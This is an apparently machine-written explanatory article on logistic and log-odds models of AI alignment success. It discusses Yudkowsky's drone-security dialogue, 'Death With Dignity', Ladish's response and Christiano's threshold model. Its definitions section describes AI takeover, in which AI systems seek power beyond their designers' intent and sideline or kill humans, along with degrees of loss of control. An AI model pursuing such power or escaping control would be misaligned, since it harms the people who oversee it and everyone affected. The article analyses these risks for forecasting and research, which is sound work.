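# The logistic model of success in AI alignment, and why estimates near 1 percent and 90 percent are disputed

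## Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers disagree about how likely alignment is to succeed before someone builds AI so powerful that a failure would be catastrophic. Some put the chance of disaster near 1 percent, others above 90 percent. Some researchers reason about these estimates with a logistic model, in which effort multiplies the odds of success instead of adding a fixed number of percentage points to the probability. The same work then changes the probability a lot when success and failure are about equally likely, and very little when either is almost certain.

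### What counts as success

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces modern alignment research back to that warning. It also uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of five things a system could be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. The choice matters because a system can follow an instruction exactly and still defeat the intention behind it.

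Most working definitions of alignment refer to what people intend. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and add that the current emphasis is on behaviour. This is because scientists can measure behaviour but, according to the previous year's edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Forecasts about alignment concern systems that do not exist yet, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes in its definition that systems keep doing what people want as they become more capable. Present trends do not settle whether they will. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have so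 far also been better aligned on several measures, but the improvement has not kept pace with the rising stakes.

Even with alignment defined, "failure" can mean several different events, which Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* Failing means a loss-of-control scenario, often called AI takeover, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans "sidelined, or dead". Solving the problem requires more than avoiding takeover. Developers must also build superintelligent agents and become able to draw out their main beneficial abilities safely.

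Some outcomes fall between solving the problem and failing. Humanity could avoid the problem by not building such agents, which is the present situation. It could also "handle" the problem, in Carlsmith's term, by building the agents and using them only for a few safe tasks or under heavy restrictions. In both cases alignment stays unsolved, but nobody loses control. Control can also be lost even though one developer solves the problem, if another developer's rogue system is already loose and it is too late to stop it.

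Takeover and extinction are different events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared official and academic definitions of loss of control and found that they differ on how bad the event must be and whether people could recover from it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, and is the only degree that covers human extinction.

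Suppose a forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that developers build superintelligent agents without solving alignment, a 50 percent chance that takeover follows if they do, and a 50 percent chance that a takeover ends in extinction. Leaving aside other routes to disaster, the forecaster could truthfully put the risk from misaligned AI at 80, 40 or 20 percent, depending on which event the questioner meant.

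In discussions of logistic models, the success probability is the chance that people build advanced AI without an alignment failure that ends in catastrophe. Risk, or p(doom), is the chance of that catastrophe. Some writers use "catastrophe" to mean takeover, while others mean extinction or permanent loss of human control, so an estimate is clear only if its author says which event it covers.

### Why people put a number on it

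A probability of AI catastrophe lets people compare AI with other dangers and judge whether another year of research or another billion dollars would change much. But it rests on weaker evidence than an insurer's probabilities do. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts it with John Graunt's 1662 calculation, from parish death records, that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his figure. No records exist of earlier civilisations building superintelligence, so a p(doom) expresses somebody's degree of belief.

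The term "p(doom)" began as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning and AI risk, and some of the people most worried about AI now dislike it. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complains that it can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years, among other things. A footnote adds that some speakers also use it for nuclear war and climate change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, objects to exchanging these estimates at all. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he suggests instead asking people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, because the answer reveals more about how they think things work.

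That is a fair complaint about conversation, but estimating how much a given effort helps still requires numbers, and their scale matters a good deal.

### Odds, log-odds and bits

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A 20 percent chance of success has odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1:4. An even chance has odds of 1:1, and a 90 percent chance has odds of 9:1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, so odds of 9:1 give 9/10.

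Doubling the odds is not doubling the probability. Nobody can double a 90 percent chance, but the odds of 9:1 can double to 18:1, which is 18/19 or about 95 percent. Odds have no ceiling, though they do have a floor at zero. Taking the logarithm removes the floor as well. The log-odds, which statisticians also call the logit, are

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

and can be any number at all. They are zero at 50 percent, negative below it and positive above it. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, multiplying the odds by some factor always adds the same amount to L, wherever one starts.

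Log-odds in base 2 are measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds. A 20 percent chance is −2 bits, because its odds of 1:4 are two halvings from even, and an 80 percent chance is +2 bits. The formula uses natural logarithms, in which one bit is about 0.693.

*log odds are better than probabilities* recommends the log-odds scale for Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief. In odds form, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Taking base-2 logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so an observation twice as probable in worlds where alignment succeeds as in worlds where it fails adds one bit. In the logistic model of alignment, the added bits come from work instead of observation, but the arithmetic is the same.

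### The curve and its slope

Solving the definition of L for p gives the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Plotted against L, this is an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly from near zero, climbs steeply through 50 percent at L = 0, and flattens out below 100 percent, which it never reaches. If L is in bits, 2 replaces e. Howes (2020) points out in *Defence from extinction and log-odds* that nearly all the change in probability happens in a narrow range, between L = −5 (0.7 percent) and L = 5 (99.3 percent).

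The slope at any point comes from differentiating the formula, and it simplifies neatly:

dp/dL = e^(−L) / (1 + e^(−L))² = p(1 − p)

The slope of the logistic curve is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at 50 percent, 0.09 at 90 percent, and about 0.01 at 1 percent. A small change in the log-odds therefore moves the probability about 25 times as much at 50 percent as at 1 percent.

A full doubling is a fairly large push, so it is worth working out exactly.

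| Chance of success | Odds | Log-odds in bits | Slope p(1 − p) | Chance after one doubling | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1:99 | −6.63 | 0.01 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1:9 | −3.17 | 0.09 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 20% | 1:4 | −2 | 0.16 | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 | 0.25 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 4:1 | 2 | 0.16 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 90% | 9:1 | 3.17 | 0.09 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99:1 | 6.63 | 0.01 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

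The logistic curve has the same slope at 10 and 90 percent, but doubling the odds raises the chance of success more from 10 percent, because the curve gets steeper just above 10 percent and flatter above 90. Near the bottom of the curve, doubling the odds roughly doubles the chance of success. Near the top, it roughly halves the chance of failure, from 10 percent to 5.3 or from 1 percent to 0.5. Both reductions look small in percentage points, but may not seem small to someone who cares about the remaining risk.

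Williams (2015), in *Logistic Regression, Part II*, fits a logistic model and an additive, linear model to the grades of 32 students, some of whom took a class with a teaching method known as PSI. In the logistic model, PSI multiplies the odds of an A by 10.79. A student with a 1 percent chance rises to 9.8 percent, one with 50 percent to 91.5, and one with 99 percent to 99.9. The linear model adds about 38 percentage points for every student, so a 1 percent chance becomes 39 percent and a 90 percent chance becomes 128 percent, which is impossible.

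Williams could estimate the multiplier from 32 grades, but nobody has a set of finished attempts at aligning superintelligence, so the multiplier for alignment research has to come from argument. The S-shape is also uncertain. Williams grants that other curves might be just as plausible in a given case, and Howes cites the statistical point that people favour the logit largely because it is mathematically convenient, which is not evidence that it matches the real world.

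Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 can be written as log-odds, which only changes the units, like quoting a temperature in Fahrenheit. The logistic model also assumes that each unit of effort adds the same amount of log-odds, an empirical claim that could be false. Early work might add more log-odds than late work, or a whole line of research might add nothing until its last piece is complete.

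If the second claim holds, the value of any one contribution depends on everything else. The lecture notes *Logistic Regression* show this with two inputs. When one is large enough to push the probability near 1, changing the other barely affects it. In alignment, the same research result could raise the chance of success by many percentage points if the problem is moderately hard and developers are moderately careful, but by almost none if the problem is very easy or nearly hopeless. This is why people argue about where on the curve humanity stands. Holden Karnofsky, a funder and writer on AI risk, writes in *Success without dignity* (2023) that "we aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve", borrowing Yudkowsky's phrase, and concludes that marginal effort is especially valuable.

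### How far apart the estimates are

Odds also give a better sense of the distance between two forecasters. Success estimates of 1 percent and 90 percent correspond to odds of 1:99 and 9:1, which differ by a factor of 9 × 99 = 891. That is 9.8 bits, or nearly ten doublings. Starting from 1 percent, the first three doublings of the odds raise the probability to only 7.5 percent. The seventh alone raises it from 39 to 56 percent, and the tenth brings it to 91 percent. The early doublings seem to achieve little on the probability scale, but without them the later ones would end far below 91 percent.

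The same conversion works on published figures. Cosmos Institute gives Yudkowsky's p(doom), the probability that machines wipe out humanity, as roughly 95 to 100 percent, and that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as around 10 to 20 percent. A 95 percent risk means survival odds of 1:19, and a risk of 10 to 20 percent means odds between 9:1 and 4:1, so the two are six to seven and a half doublings apart. The comparison is impossible at 100 percent, because a probability of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, which no finite amount of work or evidence could change.

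Some of the difference between forecasters' estimates may be only a matter of wording. The invented forecaster above could answer 80, 40 or 20 percent without changing any belief. Those answers correspond to odds of a good outcome of 1:4, 3:2 and 4:1, and the first and last differ by a factor of 16, or four doublings.

A cruder mistake is to confuse the probability of success with the risk of failure. For the same event, the two add up to 100 percent, and switching between them inverts the odds and flips the sign of the log-odds. A 1 percent chance of success is a 99 percent risk of failure. Misreading the 1 percent as the risk changes the odds of success from 1:99 to 99:1, an error of a factor of 9,801, or more than thirteen doublings.

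## Yudkowsky's logistic success curve and log-odds as a measure of progress

Yudkowsky described the logistic success curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional conversation published in November 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment nonprofit where he works. In it, an investor called Amber asks a computer-security expert called Coral for help. Amber's company has raised $100 million to build drones that will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its founder, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a prototype and a small pilot market. When Amber worries that thieves could trick the drones into handing over money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to give money to just anyone.

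Amber wants Coral to offer Topaz a few tips. Coral thinks the tips might multiply the odds of a secure system by five, if Coral can deliver them without offending him. But Coral puts those odds at 1:1,000,000, so the tips would only improve them to 1:200,000. The chance of success would rise from 0.0001 percent to 0.0005 percent, and both figures round to 0.0 percent at one decimal place.

The increase from 0 to 10 percent that Amber had hoped for is larger than it sounds. Going from odds of 1:1,000,000 to odds of 1:9 takes a factor of about 111,000, or nearly 17 doublings, and Coral's tips provide 2.3 of them.

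Coral contrasts this with a project that starts with a 15 percent chance of success, where it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30 or 80 percent. The odds of such a project are 15:85. Multiplying them by five gives 75:85, or a chance of about 47 percent. Advice of the same quality therefore adds about 32 percentage points to this project's chance and 0.0004 percentage points to Topaz's, so the first gain is about 80,000 times as large.

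Damage is just as hard to see at the bottom of the curve. Coral remarks that if Topaz heard a competitor was coming and rushed his product out, his chances might fall by a factor of ten, again from 0.0 percent to 0.0 percent. A tenfold drop in odds would take the 15 percent project below 2 percent.

A low starting point would matter less if Topaz could keep finding fivefold improvements in his odds. Six would raise his chance of success to 1.5 percent, eight to 28 percent and nine to 66 percent. Coral's pessimism therefore also depends on the belief that no such series of improvements is available while Topaz is in charge.

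### Why a new system might start so low

Coral's first reason is novelty. Someone building a simple website can look up how others defend theirs and use software that professionals have already checked. Topaz is building something new, so he would have to invent good practices himself.

He would also have to protect the drones against people looking for their weak points. Ordinary testing finds the bugs that turn up often. If a flaw appears on one input in a billion, a million random tests would have about a 0.1 percent chance of hitting it, and the company would reasonably conclude that the drones worked. But a thief who found that input could use it every time. Coral uses the term "adverse optimization" for searching a huge space of possibilities to find the rare ones that make the system misbehave.

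Many good programmers have what Coral calls ordinary paranoia. They imagine an attack and block it, for example by adding a password. Coral thinks that a new system under attack needs the rarer "security mindset". People with this mindset look for shaky assumptions in the argument that a system is safe, then redesign the system so that its safety no longer depends on them. This kind of security is hard to add later, because a weakness can lie in any part that an attacker can reach or that interacts with such a part. Coral's very optimistic minimum for the extra work is two years or 50 percent more development time, whichever is less. Better tools do not remove the delay relative to a careless competitor, who can use the same tools to go faster still.

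The last difficulty is that Topaz, a founder without the security mindset, cannot easily tell who has it, so he is likely to hire someone who merely sounds serious about risk. Even a good adviser would have to win an argument every time safety required the company to give something up. Coral would want three experienced security professionals working full time, one of them a cofounder. As evidence that the skill is rare even among successful people, Coral points to the many websites that require a capital letter and a number in every password, and so accept "Password1!" while rejecting a much stronger string of random words.

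Coral never derives the figure of a million to one, but multiplying small probabilities can produce a number like it. Suppose a secure drone system needs six things to go right, each with a one-in-ten chance. If the six are independent, the chance that all of them happen is one in a million. They probably aren't independent, though, because a leader who understood security would also be more likely to hire well, plan early and accept delays. If finding such a leader has a one-in-ten chance and makes each of the other five things 80 percent likely, the overall chance is at least 0.1 × 0.8⁵, or about 3.3 percent, which is more than 30,000 times higher. This supports Coral's view that replacing the leader would help far more than advising him, but it also means that anyone who multiplies small probabilities must account for how the events depend on each other.

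Near the end, Coral suggests that the same reasoning might apply wherever people demand robustness from a complex system under strong "external or internal" optimization. Readers took AI to be the real subject. Even with no thief involved, a powerful AI system would itself search for ways to reach its goals, and could find ones its developers never imagined.

### Doubts about the security analogy

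*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* also appeared on a discussion forum, where several readers disputed the comparison. One, who had worked for a company that helped businesses prevent identity theft, argued that lax security is often a sensible choice. Banks lose money to fraud every year, but the losses are a tiny part of their costs, and they can reimburse the victims. If the security experts were right, this reader said, the world's financial system should be about to collapse. Another replied that a company with many small security holes should worry that one might unexpectedly grow.

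A longer criticism used PayPal as a counterexample. The company started with no idea that fraud would be a problem, then succeeded largely because it was good at fighting it. Topaz wants to work in roughly that order.

These are good objections to Coral's view of ordinary companies, and Coral partly concedes them, agreeing that fixing bugs as they appear may be the best use of limited resources when a failure destroys nothing important. PayPal and the banks could lose money, learn from it and carry on, but an AI takeover that ends in extinction would allow no second attempt. The objections therefore apply to AI only if developers can expect smaller failures first and those failures resemble the large one closely enough for developers to learn how to prevent it.

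The same critic also denied that every exposed part of a system has to be robust. Qubes, a security-focused operating system, runs programs in separate virtual machines, so an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others. Roughly speaking, its designers need to perfect only the software that keeps the machines apart. Others answered that Qubes works because its designers put security ahead of speed and convenience from the start, as Coral recommends. Qubes also cannot protect valuable data from a flaw in the program that handles it.

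Qubes shows that a clever design can shrink a problem that looked enormous, and the same might be true of alignment. A commenter who defended the dialogue reported that Yudkowsky considers corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people, one of the most likely routes to an easy solution. If developers could train a good enough version of it into AI systems, they would not need to get everything else right the first time.

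The critic also questioned Coral's one-in-a-million estimate, asking whether Coral could make a million predictions like this one and be wrong only once. Probably nobody could. If even one in a thousand projects that looked this hopeless to Coral went on to succeed, the right odds would be 1:999, and the tips, which multiply the odds by five, would raise the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. That gain is still small, but it is a thousand times what Coral expects. The logistic arithmetic is the same for both estimates, but they put Topaz at different points on the curve, and the analogy with computer security cannot determine Topaz's odds to within a factor of a thousand.

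### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky applied the curve to humanity in a post known as "Death With Dignity". Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises the post as three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work; the right thing to do is to maximise the log-odds of humanity's survival; and the way to do that is to think of oneself as helping humanity die with dignity. Success here means survival, so failure means extinction rather than a milder loss of control.

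The post's date caused confusion about whether it was serious. The title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, was a joke, and so was an answer at the end inviting worried readers to treat the whole post as one. But Ladish had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days, and thought the post overstated his view only slightly, if at all.

Yudkowsky places humanity so low in the "basement" of the curve that doubling its chances of survival would take them "from 0% to 0%". Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives will find it hard to be motivated by that. He therefore proposes measuring progress in bits of dignity, where a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival adds one bit. Strictly, a bit doubles the odds, but when the chance is this small, the two are almost the same. On a graph of log-odds, the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line,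 and doubling the odds is as visible at the bottom as in the middle.

Yudkowsky never says what "0%" stands for, and commenters wondered what he meant. A chance that still rounds to 0 at the nearest whole percent after doubling must have started below 0.25 percent. A colleague at MIRI thought one in a billion would be a crazy estimate and did not believe that Yudkowsky held it. The colleague's own estimate was also much higher than one in 100,000, but that figure was not low enough to suggest a misunderstanding. Chances of 0.25 percent, one in 100,000 and one in a billion all round to 0 percent, but they are about 9, 17 and 30 doublings of the odds below an even chance, so they imply very different amounts of remaining work.

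Measuring progress in bits lets people agree on the size of a contribution without agreeing on how bad things are. If one person puts the chance of survival at 1 percent and another puts it at 50, a project worth one bit adds about 1 percentage point to the first estimate and about 17 to the second. Real projects may not multiply the odds by the same factor in both cases, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a model of this in a comment on the post.

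Bits also add up, so ten projects worth one bit each would raise a 0.1 percent chance of survival to just over 50 percent. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity would survive with enough bits, but tells readers not to get their hopes up. He expects a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, and further bad news to make the situation look worse. Karnofsky, who thinks humanity is higher on the curve, draws a much more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic.

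Dignity in this sense does not mean accepting death calmly. Yudkowsky dismisses that reading because giving up would not increase anybody's chance of survival.

### The temptation to assume good luck

In the drone dialogue, Amber eventually sees that the company can succeed only if Coral is wrong, and therefore offers to "condition on everything you say being false". Coral can imagine somebody reasoning like this once in a lifetime, but Amber does it whenever victory starts to look unlikely.

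Each assumption seems reasonable to the person making it, because the plan is hopeless without it, but the probabilities multiply. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a one-in-100,000 chance of being real.

Yudkowsky repeats the warning in the 2022 post. He allows that something may turn out better than his model predicts, but this could happen in many ways, and he thinks it is unlikely to happen in the particular way someone has chosen to rely on. People who have relied for years on a convenient assumption will then be badly placed to use the luck they do get. He would rather they kept an accurate picture of the situation and built up the resources and judgment to take advantage of unexpected luck.

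An example with invented numbers shows why this could be the better strategy. Suppose a plan is certain to work if three independent facts are true, and each has a one-in-ten chance. The plan then has a 0.1 percent chance of saving humanity. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance of some favourable surprise, and that general preparation would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point if it occurs. The preparation adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival, twice as much as the plan, although nobody can say in advance which surprise it is for. With other numbers, the specific plan could be better. Yudkowsky argues that people tend to leave out the probabilities of their assumptions, which makes the specific plan always look better.

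Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to ethics. Someone desperate enough might consider raising money by lying to the public about how much hope there is, or doing something worse. Such schemes look justified only to someone who assumes they would save the world, and he thinks they would not.

### Log-odds as something to maximise

Measuring progress in bits is not itself a problem. One commenter on the post noted that people measure wealth in dollars without assuming that every dollar is equally valuable to them. But Yudkowsky also recommends pursuing bits, and another commenter showed that this can go wrong.

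Suppose one policy gives humanity a fixed 0.5 percent chance of survival. A second policy is a gamble, equally likely to lead to a 0.1 percent chance of survival or a 1 percent chance. The gamble's overall chance of survival is the average of the two, 0.55 percent, so anyone who simply wants humanity to survive should take it.

| Situation | Chance of survival | Log-odds in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Certain option | 0.5% | −7.64 |
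| Gamble, before the result | 0.55% | −7.50 |
| Gamble, bad result | 0.1% | −9.96 |
| Gamble, good result | 1% | −6.63 |
| Average log-odds of the two results | – | −8.30 |

Someone who averages the log-odds of the two results gets −8.30 bits, which is worse than the −7.64 bits of the certain option, so they reject the gamble and accept a lower chance of survival. The bad result lowers the log-odds by more than the good result raises them, because below 50 percent each further percentage point adds less log-odds than the one before.

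The ranking also depends on when one calculates the log-odds. Before the result is known, the gamble amounts to a 0.55 percent chance of survival, or −7.50 bits, and beats the certain option. If the log-odds are calculated after the result and then averaged, the gamble loses. The commenter called such a goal incoherent because it conflicts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. If the only two outcomes are survival and extinction, a person who satisfies those axioms and prefers survival must always choose the option with the higher overall probability of survival.

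A person who maximises average log-odds would also have a reason to avoid learning things. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be harder than expected, with a 0.1 percent chance of survival, or easier, with a 1 percent chance, and a free test would reveal which. The log-odds are −7.50 bits before the test and average −8.30 bits afterwards. Taking the test appears to lower the average log-odds by 0.8 bits, even though it changes only what people know.

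Refusing the test could lower humanity's chance of survival. Suppose people who learned the bad news could switch to a better plan and double their chance from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The test would then raise the overall chance of survival from 0.55 to 0.6 percent. But the average log-odds after the test would be −7.80 bits, still lower than the −7.50 without it, so someone following the rule would refuse the test.

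Above 50 percent, the error is in the opposite direction. If the certain option is a 99.5 percent chance of survival, and the gamble leads to 99 or 99.9 percent with equal probability, the gamble has the higher average log-odds, but it raises the overall risk of extinction from 0.5 to 0.55 percent.

The commenter also pointed out an easy way to avoid these contradictions, which appear when people average the bits themselves. A policy with a higher overall probability of survival always has higher log-odds, so anyone who works out each policy's overall probability before converting it to bits will make the same choice as someone who compares the probabilities directly.

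### The comparison with repeated bets

A reply in the same thread defended the pursuit of bits as a rule of thumb for a long game, comparing humanity to a gambler who will have many more chances to bet. Such a gambler should refuse a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling all their money and a 49 percent chance of losing it. The bet is slightly favourable on average, but a gambler who took it ten times would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of still having any money. It is safer to stake a fraction of the money each time, so that gains and losses multiply and no single loss takes everything.

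According to the reply, pursuing log-odds makes sense for people if they expect further opportunities to multiply their odds, do not expect an opportunity to add a lot of probability at once, and might eventually get far enough up the curve for further gains to shrink.

An invented example shows why these conditions matter. Humanity starts with a 0.1 percent chance of survival and must choose one policy to follow in every round. The steady policy doubles the odds each round. The risky policy has a 50 percent chance of multiplying the odds by five and a 50 percent chance of reducing them to zero.

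| Rounds | Chance of survival, steady policy | Chance of survival, risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 0.1% |

With up to four rounds left, the risky policy gives the better chance of survival. From the fifth round on, the steady policy does better, and after ten rounds its chance is about 500 times as high. The risky policy's successes eventually add less because the chance of survival cannot exceed 100 percent, but its failures remain just as final.

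A person who always maximised log-odds would choose the steady policy in every row, since a probability of zero has infinitely negative log-odds. That choice is right only in a long game. So whether the advice to collect bits is good depends on how much time is left before someone builds superintelligence, and how many separate opportunities to improve the odds will come up in that time. Yudkowsky's pessimism may therefore weaken the case for this advice, because if nobody has a plan and time is short, humanity may be closer to the one-round case.

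The original commenter raised a different difficulty. Anyone who expects to gain ten bits over the coming years should already think survival about as likely as those bits would make it. Ten doublings of the odds would raise a 0.1 percent chance to about 50 percent, so a person who expects them cannot consistently put the chance at 0.1 percent today.

Measuring a project's bits by the difference it makes compared with leaving it undone avoids double counting. Yudkowsky's wording allows this, since he speaks of more dignity than humanity would "otherwise" have obtained. A forecast of 0.1 percent can already include a hundred useful projects. Each still matters, because the figure would be lower without it, but adding its bits to the 0.1 percent would count them twice.

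The commenter still granted that bits can be a useful guide. Some computer programs solve a puzzle with many constraints by repeatedly changing one thing so that fewer constraints fail, although only a solution with no failures counts. Researchers also train game-playing programs by rewarding them for each level they clear, even when the real aim is to finish the game. In both cases, the intermediate score gives the program something to improve while complete success is still far off. The defender of the bankroll comparison ended up close to this view, saying that the long-term aim is the actual probability of survival, with bits as the short-term aim until humanity has moved off the bottom of the curve.

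### Betting on being wrong

Another commenter objected that the bit-counting rule discourages sensible hedging. If the pessimistic picture might be mistaken, humanity might be near the middle of the curve, where the same effort would achieve much more. The commenter concluded that people should favour projects that help in that case.

Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that the chance of survival is 0.01 percent, and gives a 10 percent probability to a more optimistic view on which it is 50 percent. A project that doubles the odds only if the pessimistic view is right adds about 0.009 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. A project that doubles the odds only if the optimistic view is right adds about 1.67 percentage points, about 185 times as much. But the first project looks better when measured by average log-odds, which it raises by 0.9 bits, compared with 0.1 for the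 second.

The objection is correct by the standard that matters, which is the probability that humanity survives. It also resembles what Amber wanted to do, but the person in this example still gives the more optimistic view a probability of 10 percent, and the 1.67 points already include that discount. Amber ignores the discount and then makes the next decision as though Coral had been refuted.

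Yudkowsky heavily discounts hopeful plans, so he might put the probability of the happier view far below 10 percent. With these numbers, however, the conclusion reverses only if that probability is below about 0.06 percent, the point at which the two projects are equally good. Anyone who gives the happier view a higher probability than that should work mainly on projects that would help if it is right, provided that such projects exist and are as easy to carry out.

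### "Play to your outs"

Ladish accepted the goal for the sake of argument but objected to its name. An internet search for "dying with dignity" brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, so the phrase suggests giving up. He found this depressing and expected many others to lose motivation too. His replacement comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose anyway. A good player instead works out which cards could still turn the game around, called "outs", and plays as if they will draw one.

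He thinks the strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs. A player with few outs knows they will probably lose, but keeps looking for a way to win until the game ends. When they can't see an out, playing to their outs means searching for one, whether that is an alignment method that might work, unusually talented researchers, or government action that would slow the race between developers and give them more time.

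Ladish tries to distinguish the comparison from Amber's mistake, which it seems to invite because it has the player plan around an unlikely card. Successful plans will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others may not come together in time. He rejects assuming something improbable because it is comfortable. In the earlier arithmetic, a researcher may work on one of the three necessary steps but should remember that the other two are missing.

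Readers of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* were not sure that people would keep to this. A card player can count the outs left in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive, and someone who sees only one way may damage the others without noticing. A commenter argued that it is much easier to devise a plan that does great harm than one that solves alignment, so a few people who decide that extreme measures are their only out could cancel the good done by many others. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He was more worried about discouragement, because a leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that they were less motivated as a result of Yudkowsky's constant message that all plans will fail.

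One reader defended the word "dignity" on practical grounds. When every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at 0 percent, people cannot compare plans by their odds, but they may still be able to tell which is more dignified, meaning more competent and honest. If more dignified plans do have better odds, choosing them would let people make progress that they cannot yet measure. The reader offered no evidence for this link and admitted that the argument fails for anyone who doubts it.

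After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, policymakers and the public began to discuss extinction from AI much more seriously, and MIRI came to think governments were more likely to restrict the development of dangerous systems. In 2023, MIRI made influencing policy one of its main objectives. Ladish had suggested government action to gain time as one of the outs to look for.

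## Christiano's threshold model and its three parameters

Christiano posted his comment in April 2022 under Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity". He disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked the idea of valuing work by the log-odds it adds. He also sketched a model in which optimists and pessimists assign the same number of bits to the same work.

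In the model, alignment research eventually reaches some quality Q, and people solve alignment if Q is above a threshold T. Nobody knows in advance how good the research will be, so Q has a probability distribution. Christiano assumes a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal distribution but gives somewhat more probability to extreme values. It has a centre m, which research raises, and a scale s, which measures how widely the values spread around m. The standard deviation is about 1.8 times s.

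The chance that Q is no higher than some value q is

P(Q ≤ q) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q − m)/s))

Setting q equal to T gives the chance of failure, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − T)/s))

This is the logistic function again, so the log-odds of success are

L = (m − T)/s

Raising m by d adds d/s to the log-odds. This increase does not depend on T, so someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved and someone who thinks it is far out of reach should agree on how many bits a given advance adds.

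Success here means solving alignment, and failing to solve it does not always lead to catastrophe.

### The optimist and the pessimist

In Christiano's example, Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99 percent and Christiano puts it at 20 percent. Christiano then imagines that researchers find a practical way to understand an AI model's alien knowledge about the world, and that this suggests how to attack other big theoretical problems. This might cut his own estimate from 20 to 10 percent, and Yudkowsky's from 99 to 98 percent.

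The optimist sees ten times as much benefit as the pessimist in percentage points. The gap is wider as a share of the risk, which falls by half for the optimist and by about 1 percent for the pessimist. The two nearly agree when the benefit is measured in odds. The optimist's odds of success rise from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25, or 1.17 bits. The pessimist's rise from 1:99 to 1:49, a factor of 2.02, or 1.01 bits.

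If both use the same scale, the optimist puts m about 1.4 scale units above the threshold and the pessimist puts it 4.6 units below. The imagined result moves m by 0.7 or 0.8 units. The pessimist would need about six such results to reach an even chance, so the pessimist can value this one as highly as the optimist does and still expect to fail. Christiano separates how much some work helps from how doomed humanity is anyway, and thinks the real disagreement is about the second question.

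His numbers illustrate this agreement but are not evidence for it, because he chose them. If he had supposed that Yudkowsky's estimate would fall only to 98.9 percent, the gain would have been 0.14 bits, about an eighth of the optimist's. Few people could say whether a discovery would lower their risk estimate from 99 percent to 98 or to 98.9, but whether the two forecasters agree depends on that difference.

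Another commenter compared the idea to opening a combination lock without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 rules out nine tenths of the combinations, which is worth log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the lock has three dials, 6.64 bits remain, and if it has ten, 29.88 remain. People who disagree about the number of dials can still agree about the value of the digit. The commenter suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, could be such a digit. A pessimist can accept that not having to write down the goal by hand is progress and still expect the unsolved problems to kill everyone.

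The lock matches Christiano's model only while success is unlikely. With three dials and one guess, someone who knows no digits has a 0.1 percent chance of opening it, and each digit learned multiplies that chance by ten, to 1, 10 and finally 100 percent. The first digit multiplies the odds by about 10.1 and the second by 11, but the last makes success certain, an infinite gain in log-odds that no piece of research can produce in the logistic model.

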